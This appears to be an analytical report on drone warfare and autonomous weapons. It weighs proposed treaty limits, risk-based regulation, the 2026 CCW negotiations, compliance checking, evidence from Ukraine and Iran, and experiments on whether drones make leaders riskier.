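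### What the limits would do to a fleet

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or has a target profile that represents people. An infantry drone fleet would lose the drones that search for soldiers by themselves, but it could keep hand-flown and lock-on drones and use them against soldiers, because a pilot chooses the target. The Ukrainian ZIR kit could still recognise infantry to point them out to the pilot.

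The number of drones and people needed to hit soldiers on foot depends on jamming. If half of the illustrative brigade's 100 daily targets are soldiers on foot, it needs about 67 lock-on drones and 27 people a day to hit those 50. If jamming cuts nine links in ten before the pilot can lock on, the brigade needs 667 drones and 267 people. It would probably turn to fibre-optic drones or artillery first, and it might not attack many of those soldiers.

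The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but not once it is carrying passengers again in the afternoon. Under this rule the brigade's searching drones could attack tanks and artillery, but a person would have to choose targets such as houses used as command posts and pickups carrying ammunition. The rule could also save money on sensors, because the searching drones would not have to tell trucks apart.

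Limits on area and time would matter most to loitering munitions. The Harpy attacks radars, so it would meet the limit on targets, but much of its value lies in waiting for up to nine hours until a radar crew switches on. The ICRC proposes no specific time limit. If a treaty allowed one hour, the crew could keep its radar off for that hour. An army that wanted nine hours of cover would have to send nine munitions in turn, or pay for a link through which a person could check the area and renew permission every hour. Designers would have more reason to build cheap munitions with short endurance for launch close to the front. Restricting use to places without civilians would be an even harder limit to meet, because it would rule out suburbs, though open sea or desert may qualify.

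The proposed limits would leave missile defence almost unaffected, since a ship's close-in gun already meets those on targets, time and supervision. But two of the rules need careful drafting. Read literally, the rule about civilians would prohibit automatic defences over a city, where they save the most lives. Negotiators could avoid this by applying the rule to the airspace where the interception happens. A strict rule on targets would also stop an automatic gun from shooting down a hobby drone carrying a grenade, because the drone is military by use rather than by nature. The treaty would need an exception for such drones.

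How hard the ban on unpredictable weapons would be to meet depends on the meaning of "sufficiently". It would be easy to meet if it only required engineers to freeze the software before launch, but very hard if "explain" meant giving the reason for each decision, because image-recognition software generally cannot show why it identified a shape as a tank.

### Regulating by degree of risk

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban on unpredictable weapons has no obvious threshold. They also consider predictability too narrow a test, because a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable if it can do hardly any damage.

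Assessors would consider four things together, using a method from climate policy. Hazard covers the weapon itself, including its explosive, its range and how it might fail. Exposure means who and what is within reach. Vulnerability covers whatever makes those people easier to harm, such as being unable to leave. Response means the safeguards, such as remote deactivation or software that keeps the weapon inside a set area. The same drone would get a different rating over a desert than over a town. The assessors would then combine the severity of a possible harm with its likelihood, as in this example, which is meant as a starting point.

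| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The risk rating depends partly on the strength of the evidence. A likelihood below 20% based on weak knowledge can count the same as one of 20–40% based on strong knowledge, which would raise the rating of a serious harm from negligible to high. This is a good rule for new weapons, because nobody has much data on them.

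The last step is to decide how much risk the international community will accept. Blanchard and colleagues suggest a ratio. The numerator is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, multiplied by the general weight of that principle. The denominator is the importance of the military benefit, multiplied by the weight of that interest. For example, if interference scores 4, the benefit scores 2 and the weights are equal, the ratio is 2, and protecting the principle should come first. The paper assigns no actual values, because people could dismiss the numbers as arbitrary.

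The matrix's risk rating depends heavily on whether one counts a single launch or a full day of launches. If each of the brigade's lock-on drones has a 1% chance of hitting the wrong object, and such a hit counts as serious, the risk from a single launch is negligible. Over a day of 133 launches, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 74%, which makes the risk extreme. The matrix also rates a 15% chance of major harm as low, although that level of risk would be unacceptable for an airliner.

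The authors concede that two regulators using their risk-based method may rate the same weapon differently. This is a serious weakness among rival states, since each government would be tempted to understate the risk of its own weapons. The ICRC's limits are cruder, but outsiders can argue about whether a drone was targeting people, or flew for more than an hour, without first agreeing on a probability. The risk-based method would probably work better inside a defence ministry, for deciding what to do with the weapons a treaty permits.

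### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without saying whether it would be binding.

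The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft of 18 December, would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. It does not ban targeting people.

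The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it a week later at a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The agreed elements describe the weapons, confirm that the law of war applies, require control and human judgment, and set out measures on risk and responsibility. His summary did not mention banning the targeting of people or limiting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature, both of which the ICRC had asked for in August.

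One part of the text is stricter than US policy. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose. A drone that can choose its own targets would count as autonomous even if its owner planned to keep a pilot in charge, whereas under the American directive that plan can exempt it from senior review. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the planners determined themselves. The swarm in Noah Tan's example would therefore count as autonomous if it could not tell the scattered tanks from others.

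Several governments thought too much had been given up to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. France said the missing elements included limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, which had been in the December draft. The United States and Russia also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

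In October a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in favour, according to A News. The vote shows that the opponents are isolated, but it is not binding, and many of the states in favour probably have no such weapons to give up.

The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had jointly asked beforehand for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported.

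Early on 21 November the parties settled for less. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and will recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate is a modest step forward from the previous one, since the experts must now work on an instrument itself and not just its elements, but the states that oppose binding rules can still block them in 2028.

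Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions. Türkiye does not want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty, and Israel also signalled its opposition, as IBTimes UK reported.

The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Its delegate had argued in September that the legal and technical questions need more time, and that governments should exchange information on their practice because the technology is changing fast. A detailed treaty could go out of date, but at the pace drones are changing in Ukraine, armed forces will have settled many questions through practice within five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states can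 negotiate a treaty in 15 months, according to РБК-Україна.

Press accounts disagree about France and Germany. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among the states that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while РБК-Україна, citing the Guardian, lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's position at the September meeting partly fits both descriptions: it said the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would accept any mandate that had consensus. The Guardian's account also lists China among the states willing to support a protocol. In September, however, China asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", which commits it to very little.

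Supporters could take the treaty to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. They would probably get stricter rules, but without the United States and Russia. According to LB.ua, Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol. It would have to decide whether to accept limits that Russia had refused. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them to another forum because that could deepen divisions.

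### Checking compliance

Autonomy is easy to hide. Two drones with the same camera, processor and explosive may differ only in whether the software lets them attack without a pilot. An inspector who took one apart would learn little, and the owner could load different software the next day.

Reading the software would reveal more, but Türkiye put on record that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code or training data. Other producers would probably refuse to share theirs too, since the code could show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. Defining autonomous weapons by capability ends the argument about intentions, but states would still have to agree on when a drone counts as capable. If it counts as soon as an update could make it autonomous, the treaty covers almost every drone with a camera and a good processor. Counting only drones that already have the software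 would let owners wait until a war begins to install it.

Outside observers can get some evidence of whether a state is complying. Wreckage and radar tracks may show how far and how long a weapon flew, so limits on area and time are easier to check than a ban on targeting people. Records of how a weapon chose its target, which the US Senate's draft would require, could help investigators if the state handed them over. Force design is also a clue, since an army with 10,000 attack drones, few trained pilots and no protected radio network is unlikely to be planning for a person to choose each target. Having plenty of pilots doesn't prove that people will choose the targets, however, because the army may still have the search software ready.

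The December draft does not provide for inspections. It calls for states to review their own weapons and encourages voluntary exchanges of information. Blanchard and colleagues accept that their risk-based system would need verification too, and doubt that national legal reviews in their present form are suited to verifying compliance.

A treaty can do some good without inspectors. The ban on blinding lasers has none, and it still affects what companies offer for sale and what officers train to use. But few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas autonomy may determine whether a brigade's drones work under jamming. Governments would therefore be much more tempted to cheat on limits to autonomy. Even a government that obeyed the limits in peacetime could remove them from its whole fleet with one software update on the first day of a war, and its neighbours would have to plan for that.

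## Whether uncrewed forces can replace crewed ones

Advocates of mass and campaigners for a treaty disagree about who should decide when a drone fires, but both expect drones to do much of the fighting. Some officers and analysts doubt this, and would buy many drones but keep crewed ships, aircraft and brigades as the core of the force. The disagreement already affects budgets, since the Pentagon's chief technology officer has talked of sacrificing traditional weapons to pay for drones. A country that gave up a destroyer or a trained armoured brigade could not quickly replace it if the drones performed worse than expected.

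### The case for a crewed core

Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, set out an early version of this view in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). He argued that armies adapt to new weapons, so the results of battle change much less than the tools. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half, but few people had concluded that the tank was obsolete after heavy losses in the world wars. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and Germany's losses in 1943, including tanks built that year, equaled 113% of its starting stock.

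He made a similar comparison for artillery, which at the time caused most of the casualties. If Ukraine's count of Russian losses was right, Ukrainian guns and their spotter drones inflicted about eight casualties per hundred shells. Artillery had inflicted about two per hundred in the First World War and three in the Second, so the new figure seemed to him to continue a long trend. The most important adaptations he described were spreading out, taking cover and hiding, all of which are old.

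The tank comparison is weaker than it looks. An army that keeps its tanks under trees well behind the front to hide them from drones loses few of them but also gets little use out of them. Its loss rate would look reassuring even though drones had largely kept the tanks out of the fighting.

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) described air warfare as a contest between hiders and finders. They concluded that drones are vulnerable to attack from the air and the ground, need costly equipment and trained operators, and can be defeated by an enemy who hides his forces. Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues (2023) again took this position in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare*. They called the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2 an evolution rather than a revolution, because both are too vulnerable to air defences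 to favour the attacker.

The Reaper and the TB2 are the size of light aircraft and fly at medium altitude, where radar can detect them. An FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars and flies among the trees. The point about costly equipment therefore doesn't apply to small drones, but the points about operators and hiding largely do.

Uncrewed forces still depend on operators, whom the enemy can find and attack. The Center for a New American Security reported in February 2024 that both sides in Ukraine had used tracking software to target drone crews. It also found that jamming was the most effective way to stop drones. Uncrewed forces depend on factories too. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, Ukraine had seven drone makers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026, and its yearly capacity rose from about 5,000 drones to a projected 7 million. But Kasapoglu,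 of the Hudson Institute, describes this industry as deeply reliant on Chinese components, which a country at war with China could hardly expect to keep buying.

Some supporters of the crewed-core view adopted it only recently. Salinas and LeVay (2026) write in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* that a year earlier they saw drones as the forefront of a military revolution. They now compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they argue dominated because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry was gone, and lost when the Swiss trained good infantry again. They argue that drones likewise dominate in Ukraine because Russia failed to manoeuvre or win control of the air.

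In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published the opposite argument, that several trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars work.

### Who produced the casualty figures

The usual evidence against the crewed-core view is the share of the fighting that drones do. Published figures range from 70% to 95%, but they measure different things. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates of losses on both sides. Rob Lee, a Foreign Policy Research Institute analyst who often visits the front, discusses casualties in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine’s Drone War*. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, gives a figure for the worst parts of the front in Foreign Affairs' *America’s Drone Delusion* (2025). The highest figure, 95%, comes from Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov in Censor.NET's *Former Defence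 Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*.

| Drones' share | Share of what | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Russian casualties | Reuters, in The Straits Times, which names no estimator |
| Over 70% | Losses on both sides in 2025 | Ukrainian estimates, in Meduza |
| Up to 70% | Casualties in some parts of the front | Bronk |
| 80% | Casualties in Ukraine | Rob Lee, in ChinaTalk |
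| About 80% | Strike missions on both sides | CSIS, which gives no source |
| Over 95% | Strikes | Fedorov, in Censor.NET |

Fedorov started Ukraine's drone programme and is now raising money for its successor, so his figure deserves the most suspicion, but it may still be compatible with the others. If drones made 95% of strikes and caused 70% of casualties, each strike by other weapons, such as a salvo of shells or a large bomb, caused on average about eight times as many casualties as a drone strike. Using CSIS's figure of 80% of strikes, the ratio is less than two. In both cases, drones' share of strikes is larger than their share of casualties.

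Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones depend on how each loss is attributed. A mine may stop a vehicle, artillery may wound the crew as they climb out, and a drone may then finish off the vehicle and film it. Still, people with different interests attribute 70% or more of casualties to drones, whereas in 2023 people attributed a similar share to artillery. The fact that drones film their strikes probably doesn't explain all of that change.

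By Biddle's own measure, drones may be no more lethal per round than artillery shells. Russia has suffered some 35,000 casualties a month in 2026, according to Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine’s New Air Power Paradigm*. If drones cause 70% of them, that is 24,500 a month. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If it uses 300,000, they inflict about eight casualties per hundred drones, the same rate as Ukrainian shells in 2023, and at 500,000 the rate falls to about five.

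This comparison is rough, because many of the drones only do surveillance, others attack empty vehicles, and Stubb leads a country that supports Ukraine. But it suggests that a single drone is no deadlier than a single shell. Ukraine's advantage comes from being able to produce so many drones and steer them. That is consistent with Biddle's argument about continuity, and the advocates of mass would welcome it.

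### Hit rates and how defences adapt

In the CSIS interviews from Ukraine, the reported hit rate was 10–20% for hand-flown drones and 70–80% for drones with terminal autonomy. Other evidence fits the estimate for hand-flown drones better than the one for drones with terminal autonomy.

By the end of 2024, jamming was defeating more than 70% of radio-controlled FPV drones on both sides, according to European Security & Defence, so fewer than 30 in every 100 got through with a working link. If 15 hit, roughly half of those that got through missed for other reasons, such as a pilot's mistake, a dud or a target that moved. Lock-on lets a drone finish its attack when a jammer close to the target cuts the link, and it may also aim better than a pilot whose picture breaks up as the drone drops behind a hedge. But a force can reach a 75% hit rate only if lock-on works nearly every time and wide-area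 jamming, which cuts the link earlier, is light.

The Fourth Law, one of the sellers, claims that lock-on improves hit rates two- to fourfold, a smaller gain than the interviewees describe. That would raise a 15% hit rate to between 30% and 60%. A planner might sensibly assume 40%, still a big improvement over flying by hand, until someone publishes results from a large number of launches, including the failures.

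These rates also come from drones whose targets people chose. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that both sides were still developing AI drones in June 2025. A year later, CSIS wrote that nobody had fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, although software that recognises targets or helps with navigation had become routine in Ukraine. The 70–80% figure therefore can't be used to predict how well a drone that finds its own targets would perform.

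Defences against drones have improved much as Biddle would expect. In the summer of 2024, Ukraine began using its own drones to shoot down Russian reconnaissance drones, according to Militarnyi's *The Battle for the “Small Sky”*. Russian artillery and aircraft then found it harder to locate targets, and Ukraine could gather troops unnoticed for its breakthrough into Kursk. Russia had learned the same technique by April 2025. By winter it had so many interceptor units that the Ukrainian front, in Militarnyi's words, "began to go blind".

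An expensive reconnaissance drone that used to fly for months may now last a few days, so the hider–finder contest that Calcara and colleagues described is real. But the weapon that restored the balance between hiders and finders was another drone, and better defences against drones do not necessarily create a role for crewed aircraft, which are larger and easier to find.

### What a hit costs

A cost exchange compares what an attacker spends with what the enemy loses. A $500 drone that destroys a $50,000 truck looks like a return of 100 to 1. That comparison leaves out the drones that miss, the crews who fly them, and the vehicle, antennas, generator and batteries those crews need to launch them.

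Suppose a team of four costs $200 a day per person, including training, and its equipment costs $1,000 a day, including losses to the enemy. If the team flies ten sorties a day, these costs add $180 per sortie to the price of the drone. The cost of a hit is the cost of a sortie divided by the hit rate. For a $500 hand-flown drone that hits 15% of the time, that is $680 divided by 0.15, or about $4,500. The table uses the same method for a $700 drone with lock-on. The inputs are invented, except for the $700 price, the hit rates and the size of the team.

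| Case | Cost per hit | Value destroyed per dollar, if every hit destroys a $50,000 truck |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-flown, 15% hit rate, ten sorties a day | $4,530 | $11 |
| Hand-flown, 15%, three sorties a day | $7,330 | $7 |
| Lock-on, 75%, ten sorties a day | $1,170 | $43 |
| Lock-on, 40%, ten sorties a day | $2,200 | $23 |
| Lock-on, 40%, three sorties a day | $3,250 | $15 |

The attacker has the advantage in every row, but by a factor of 7 to 43 rather than 100. If it takes two hits to destroy a truck, the advantage halves. The number of sorties matters because crews and equipment cost the same on days when bad weather or enemy drones keep the team from flying.

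The result also depends on the enemy exposing trucks to attack. A $500 plywood decoy is a bad target even for the lock-on drone at its claimed best, and an enemy who does the same arithmetic will build thousands of them. Spreading troops out has a similar effect because a drone that would have hit a truck full of soldiers can now hit only two men on a motorcycle.

Cost-exchange comparisons don't apply to tasks that the cheap weapon can't do. Each week, Russia drops hundreds of glide bombs weighing 500 to 3,000 kilograms from crewed Su-34 aircraft more than 40 miles behind the front. Bronk argues that these bombs, more than drones, have made fortified places such as Chasiv Yar so hard to hold. They can destroy deep positions and the people in them, and Ukraine has no effective way to intercept the aircraft. A small drone may kill a soldier who steps outside, but an army could fly hundreds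 of them at a deep bunker without collapsing it.

### Whether the static front explains the drones

The two camps agree on most of the facts about Ukraine, including that drones kill more soldiers there than anything else and that the front moves slowly. They disagree about which of these causes the other.

Those who favour keeping crewed forces at the core argue that the front in Ukraine slowed before drones came to dominate it. Bronk points out that both armies lost their best armoured units early in the war and that neither controls the air. Since mid-2023, neither has been able to mount a large attack that combines tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft. Instead, small groups of infantry move slowly through minefields, and cheap drones are very good at killing such groups within 6 to 12 miles (10 to 19 kilometres) of the front. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution takes a middle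 position. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) summarises his view that drones have revolutionised close combat but that there are limits to how far they can replace manoeuvre.

Salinas and LeVay therefore predict that a well-trained army with air cover would overrun the launch sites and drive off the operators, and that drones would be "deadly nuisances" against such an army. They admit that this is untested, because nobody has seen large formations meet in the open, with plenty of drones, before either side has dug in.

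The prediction is weak because it assumes the army can advance. To overrun a drone team ten kilometres behind the front, tanks have to cross that distance while the team and others nearby watch them. A competent army would do this better than Russia did outside Kyiv in 2022, but it would face thousands of drones that Russia did not face then. Arguing that it would succeed because it is competent comes close to assuming the conclusion.

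Events in 2026 also suggest that drones can do more than produce a stalemate. Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days in February, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits this largely to Ukraine's expanded drone operations. By then, drones could strike 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front. According to The Wall Street Journal, the Institute for the Study of War said in May that Ukraine had, for the first time since 2023, begun to liberate more ground than it was losing.

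Together with Kursk, this is moderately good evidence that drones can help an attacker move, but not that they can replace the attacker's infantry, who still had to walk or drive into the villages. 200 square kilometres is also a small area on a front more than 600 miles long, so it would be rash to conclude that manoeuvre has returned.

### What the war with Iran adds

The United States fought Iran in 2026 from the air, with modern crewed aircraft and expensive missile defences, so the war provides different evidence from Ukraine's. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Iran's drones posed serious challenges for American and Gulf forces, which shows that cheap drones can trouble rich, well-trained opponents as well as exhausted ones.

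The defender's difficulty is mostly the number of incoming weapons. By CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Iranian-designed Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 alone. Firing two interceptor missiles at each drone would take about 10,600 in a month. At an illustrative $4 million each, a price in the range of the most capable types, they would cost about $42 billion. No country could afford that for long, so the defender needs guns, jammers and interceptor drones for the cheap threats.

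The price of a single shot, however, should be compared with the value of what it protects, not the price of the drone. If a $35,000 drone is about to hit a $300 million radar, a $4 million missile is worth firing. But if defenders run out of these missiles, they can't stop a ballistic missile that nothing else can intercept. Cheap interceptors therefore don't replace the expensive ones, but they let defenders save those for the targets that require them.

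In April, 155 aircraft helped to rescue the two-man crew of an F-15E, which gives an idea of the burden of having people aboard. The fuel and flying hours probably mattered less than the fact that the aircraft could not do anything else during the rescue and that each one flew where an enemy had just shot down a fighter.

Sparing crews and rescuers is a good reason to want an uncrewed aircraft for the F-15E's missions, provided that one can do them. Such an aircraft needs range, payload and some ability to survive, so it would no longer be cheap. If it costs a quarter as much as the crewed fighter, it saves money on lost aircraft only while the enemy shoots it down less than four times as often. The reduced risk to people could justify a higher loss rate, but how much higher depends on a judgment about the value of the crew. A single dramatic rescue doesn't show how often a force will have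 to mount one.

### Range and payload in the Pacific

The case for keeping crewed forces at the core is strongest in the Pacific. Bronk writes that the longest-ranged fibre-optic FPV drones in common use in Ukraine reach about 15 miles, and that most small drones have a much shorter range. American fighters have combat radii of 350 to 600 miles, and even they would need tanker aircraft to reach Taiwan from usable bases. Small drones also can't intercept fast jets at high altitude or shoot down ballistic missiles.

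Larger drones can cover the distance, but they cost far more. Bronk estimates that one-way attack drones with useful range and performance will probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and stealthy Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that would accompany fighters, $20–30 million each. A billion dollars would buy 1.4 million of the $700 Ukrainian drones, about 3,300 attack drones at $300,000 each, or 40 of the jets at $25 million each. The jets also need maintainers, armourers and guards at their bases, so a force of 40 would resemble an air force more than the massed drones of the Donbas.

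Other studies of the region reach similar conclusions about range. In June 2024 CNAS found that the United States is at a significant geographic disadvantage and needs long-range drones. War on the Rocks' *Winning the Air Battle for Taiwan* recommends a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft rather than a force built around cheap short-range drones. It gives drones a central role, a larger one than Bronk gives them.

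Bronk also points to China's purchases. China has the world's largest drone industry, yet its air force is on course to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. This suggests that Chinese planners don't expect drones to replace fighters soon, though they could be wrong. China may also be buying large numbers of drones, which are harder for outsiders to count than fighters.

Even Bronk makes an exception for Taiwan itself, whose army could use hundreds of thousands of small drones, or millions, against troops landing on its beaches. Range would hardly matter because the drones would already be there. Taiwanese and American planners can therefore reasonably buy very different forces based on the same evidence from Ukraine.

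### Ground robots and holding ground

On land, machines have taken over supply work faster than any other job. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 logistics and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026). Small drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive a truck or an ambulance near the front, and robots can now carry water and ammunition in place of those drivers. The ministry's figure counts missions, not how many of the robots arrived. Almost all of the robots have a human operator, usually connected through the Starlink satellite network.

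Claims about fighting robots need more caution. The Hoover Institution reports that a typical ground robot costs about $24,000 and that, according to Ukraine's association of robot makers, a brigade can buy 77 of them for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. The price comparison may be right, but it leaves out the vehicle's ability to carry a squad of soldiers under armour, which the robots don't do. If each robot needs its own operator, using all 77 at once would take 77 people, while the vehicle needs a crew of two or three.

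Hoover also writes that brigades increasingly use robots to take and hold ground. But the Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* says that even after well-publicised assaults by robots alone, soldiers still have to occupy and secure the position. The two accounts may differ mainly in how they use the word "hold". A robot with a machine gun can keep the enemy out of a trench for as long as its battery, ammunition and radio link last, but it can't search the cellars, take prisoners away or repair its own track.

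Soldiers in Ukraine hold their positions under miserable conditions. They stay underground because drones would find them outside, and other drones bring them supplies, as Rob Lee describes in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*. Drones make it possible to stay in these positions and let an army hold a long front with few people. This makes them a partial substitute for infantry, which is valuable for a country as short of soldiers as Ukraine.

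Ukraine has adapted its force design to use drones alongside soldiers, rather than to replace soldiers. It has a separate Unmanned Systems Force, but the Irregular Warfare Center reports that drones are also part of the ordinary force at every level. The center cites one commander who said that flying a drone is now as necessary a skill for soldiers as shooting and driving.

The evidence varies so much by task that a single answer for the whole force would mislead.

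| Task | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Watching and striking within about 20 km of the front | Drones do most of it, with crews who remain in danger |
| Supply and evacuation over the last stretch | Robots are replacing drivers, under remote control |
| Long-range attacks on cities and bases | Cheap drones add to missiles and wear down defences |
| Destroying deep fortifications | Crewed aircraft with heavy bombs still do this |
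| Holding ground | Fewer soldiers can do it with drones, but some must |
| Fighting modern aircraft over an ocean | Uncrewed jets may add to crewed ones; no war has tested them |
| Stopping a well-trained army with air cover | No test yet |
| Assault without infantry | Promises and a few demonstrations |

Fedorov told Military Times that he eventually wants to "substitute our infantry with these robots". In September 2026 he launched a private venture, the Army of Robots, which will invest in companies and test their machines with troops. His first target is a confirmed battlefield result from a humanoid-like robot within six months, or by late March 2027. His second is for robots to do the most dangerous parts of an assault, with no infantry alongside, within a year.

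Humanoid robots were not in combat when he said this, and he illustrated the plan with an AI-generated film. Even in the film, people enter the position once the robots have cleared it. A robot killing one soldier by March would prove little about whether robots can replace soldiers. The assault would be much better evidence, especially if independent observers could establish how many people operated the robots, how many robots it took, and who was in the trench a week later.

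## Whether leaders take more risks when no crew is exposed

Uncrewed systems may change which risks a government is willing to take, even where they only supplement crewed ones. A president who would not send a pilot to photograph a rival's missile sites may send a drone, because no pilot can be killed or captured if the rival shoots it down. Critics fear that leaders will therefore start more confrontations, and that one of these confrontations will escalate into war.

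The moral-hazard argument is that people take more risks when a loss would harm them less, as a driver with good insurance may park in a rougher street. Economists normally use the term when somebody else bears part of the loss. A government that flies more because losing a drone does less harm than losing a crewed aircraft is making a reasonable choice. The hazard is that some of the danger falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as civilians near the border or soldiers who will have to fight if the crisis escalates.

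### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a reconnaissance flight along a disputed border is worth 10 to a government, and the rival has a 20% chance of shooting the aircraft down. If the government rates the harm of losing a crewed aircraft at 100, the expected harm is 20, so it refuses the flight. If it rates the harm of losing a drone at 10, the expected harm is 2, so it approves the flight. At these odds, it will approve any flight where it rates the harm of losing the aircraft below 50.

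Suppose the government used to order two crewed flights a year, for emergencies, and now orders 20 drone flights instead. It retaliates for half the crewed aircraft it loses, but for only a tenth of the drones.

| Case | Flights a year | Expected shootdowns | Expected retaliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Uncrewed, same number of flights | 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Uncrewed, five times the flights | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
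| Uncrewed, ten times the flights | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |

Each drone flight is a fifth as likely as a crewed flight to lead to retaliation, but the government retaliates twice as often if it flies 20 drone missions instead of two crewed ones. Drones reduce the number of retaliations only if flights increase less than fivefold. However, retaliation for a lost drone may be milder. If it does less than half as much harm as retaliation for a dead crew, even the 20 drone flights do less expected harm than the two crewed ones.

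Researchers can test in experiments how readily people launch a mission or retaliate for a loss. It is much harder to find out how many more flights a government will order over ten years, and the total risk depends just as much on that number.

### Officers who plan missions

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, has run several of the main experiments. For his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), he asked 78 officers at two Air Force colleges whether they would advise attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. He told them all that the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate likelihood of success. Two of the 25 officers offered ground troops advised it, compared with eight of 26 offered crewed bombers and 17 of 27 offered drones.

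The groups were small, so the true figure for drones could be from about 43% to 80%, but even the bottom of that range is far above the 8% for ground troops. Ten of the officers who were offered drones still refused. One officer worried that a failed attack could trigger the use of the weapons it was meant to destroy, a risk that remains when no crew is exposed.

Lin-Greenberg also had seven teams plan a spying flight near a hostile border, with a Predator drone and a crewed MC-12 aircraft to choose from. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. He had told them that the two aircraft collected intelligence equally well, so the game shows that officers prefer drones when they have the choice. Because he had asked them to plan a flight, it doesn't show that they would have cancelled the mission without a drone. Not every team treated the drone as expendable. One kept it farther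 from the target to protect it, although this would probably produce worse pictures.

His later experiment, *Wargame of Drones* (2022), examined how teams respond to the loss of an aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a shootdown. In four games the enemy had destroyed a Predator drone, and in the other three an MC-12 with four people aboard. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, but none of the four that lost a drone did. One officer summed up his team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred protests, a higher state of alert, fighter escorts or a show of force.

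If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to propose strikes anyway, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three whose crews had died. Seven games are very few, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar story. They too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

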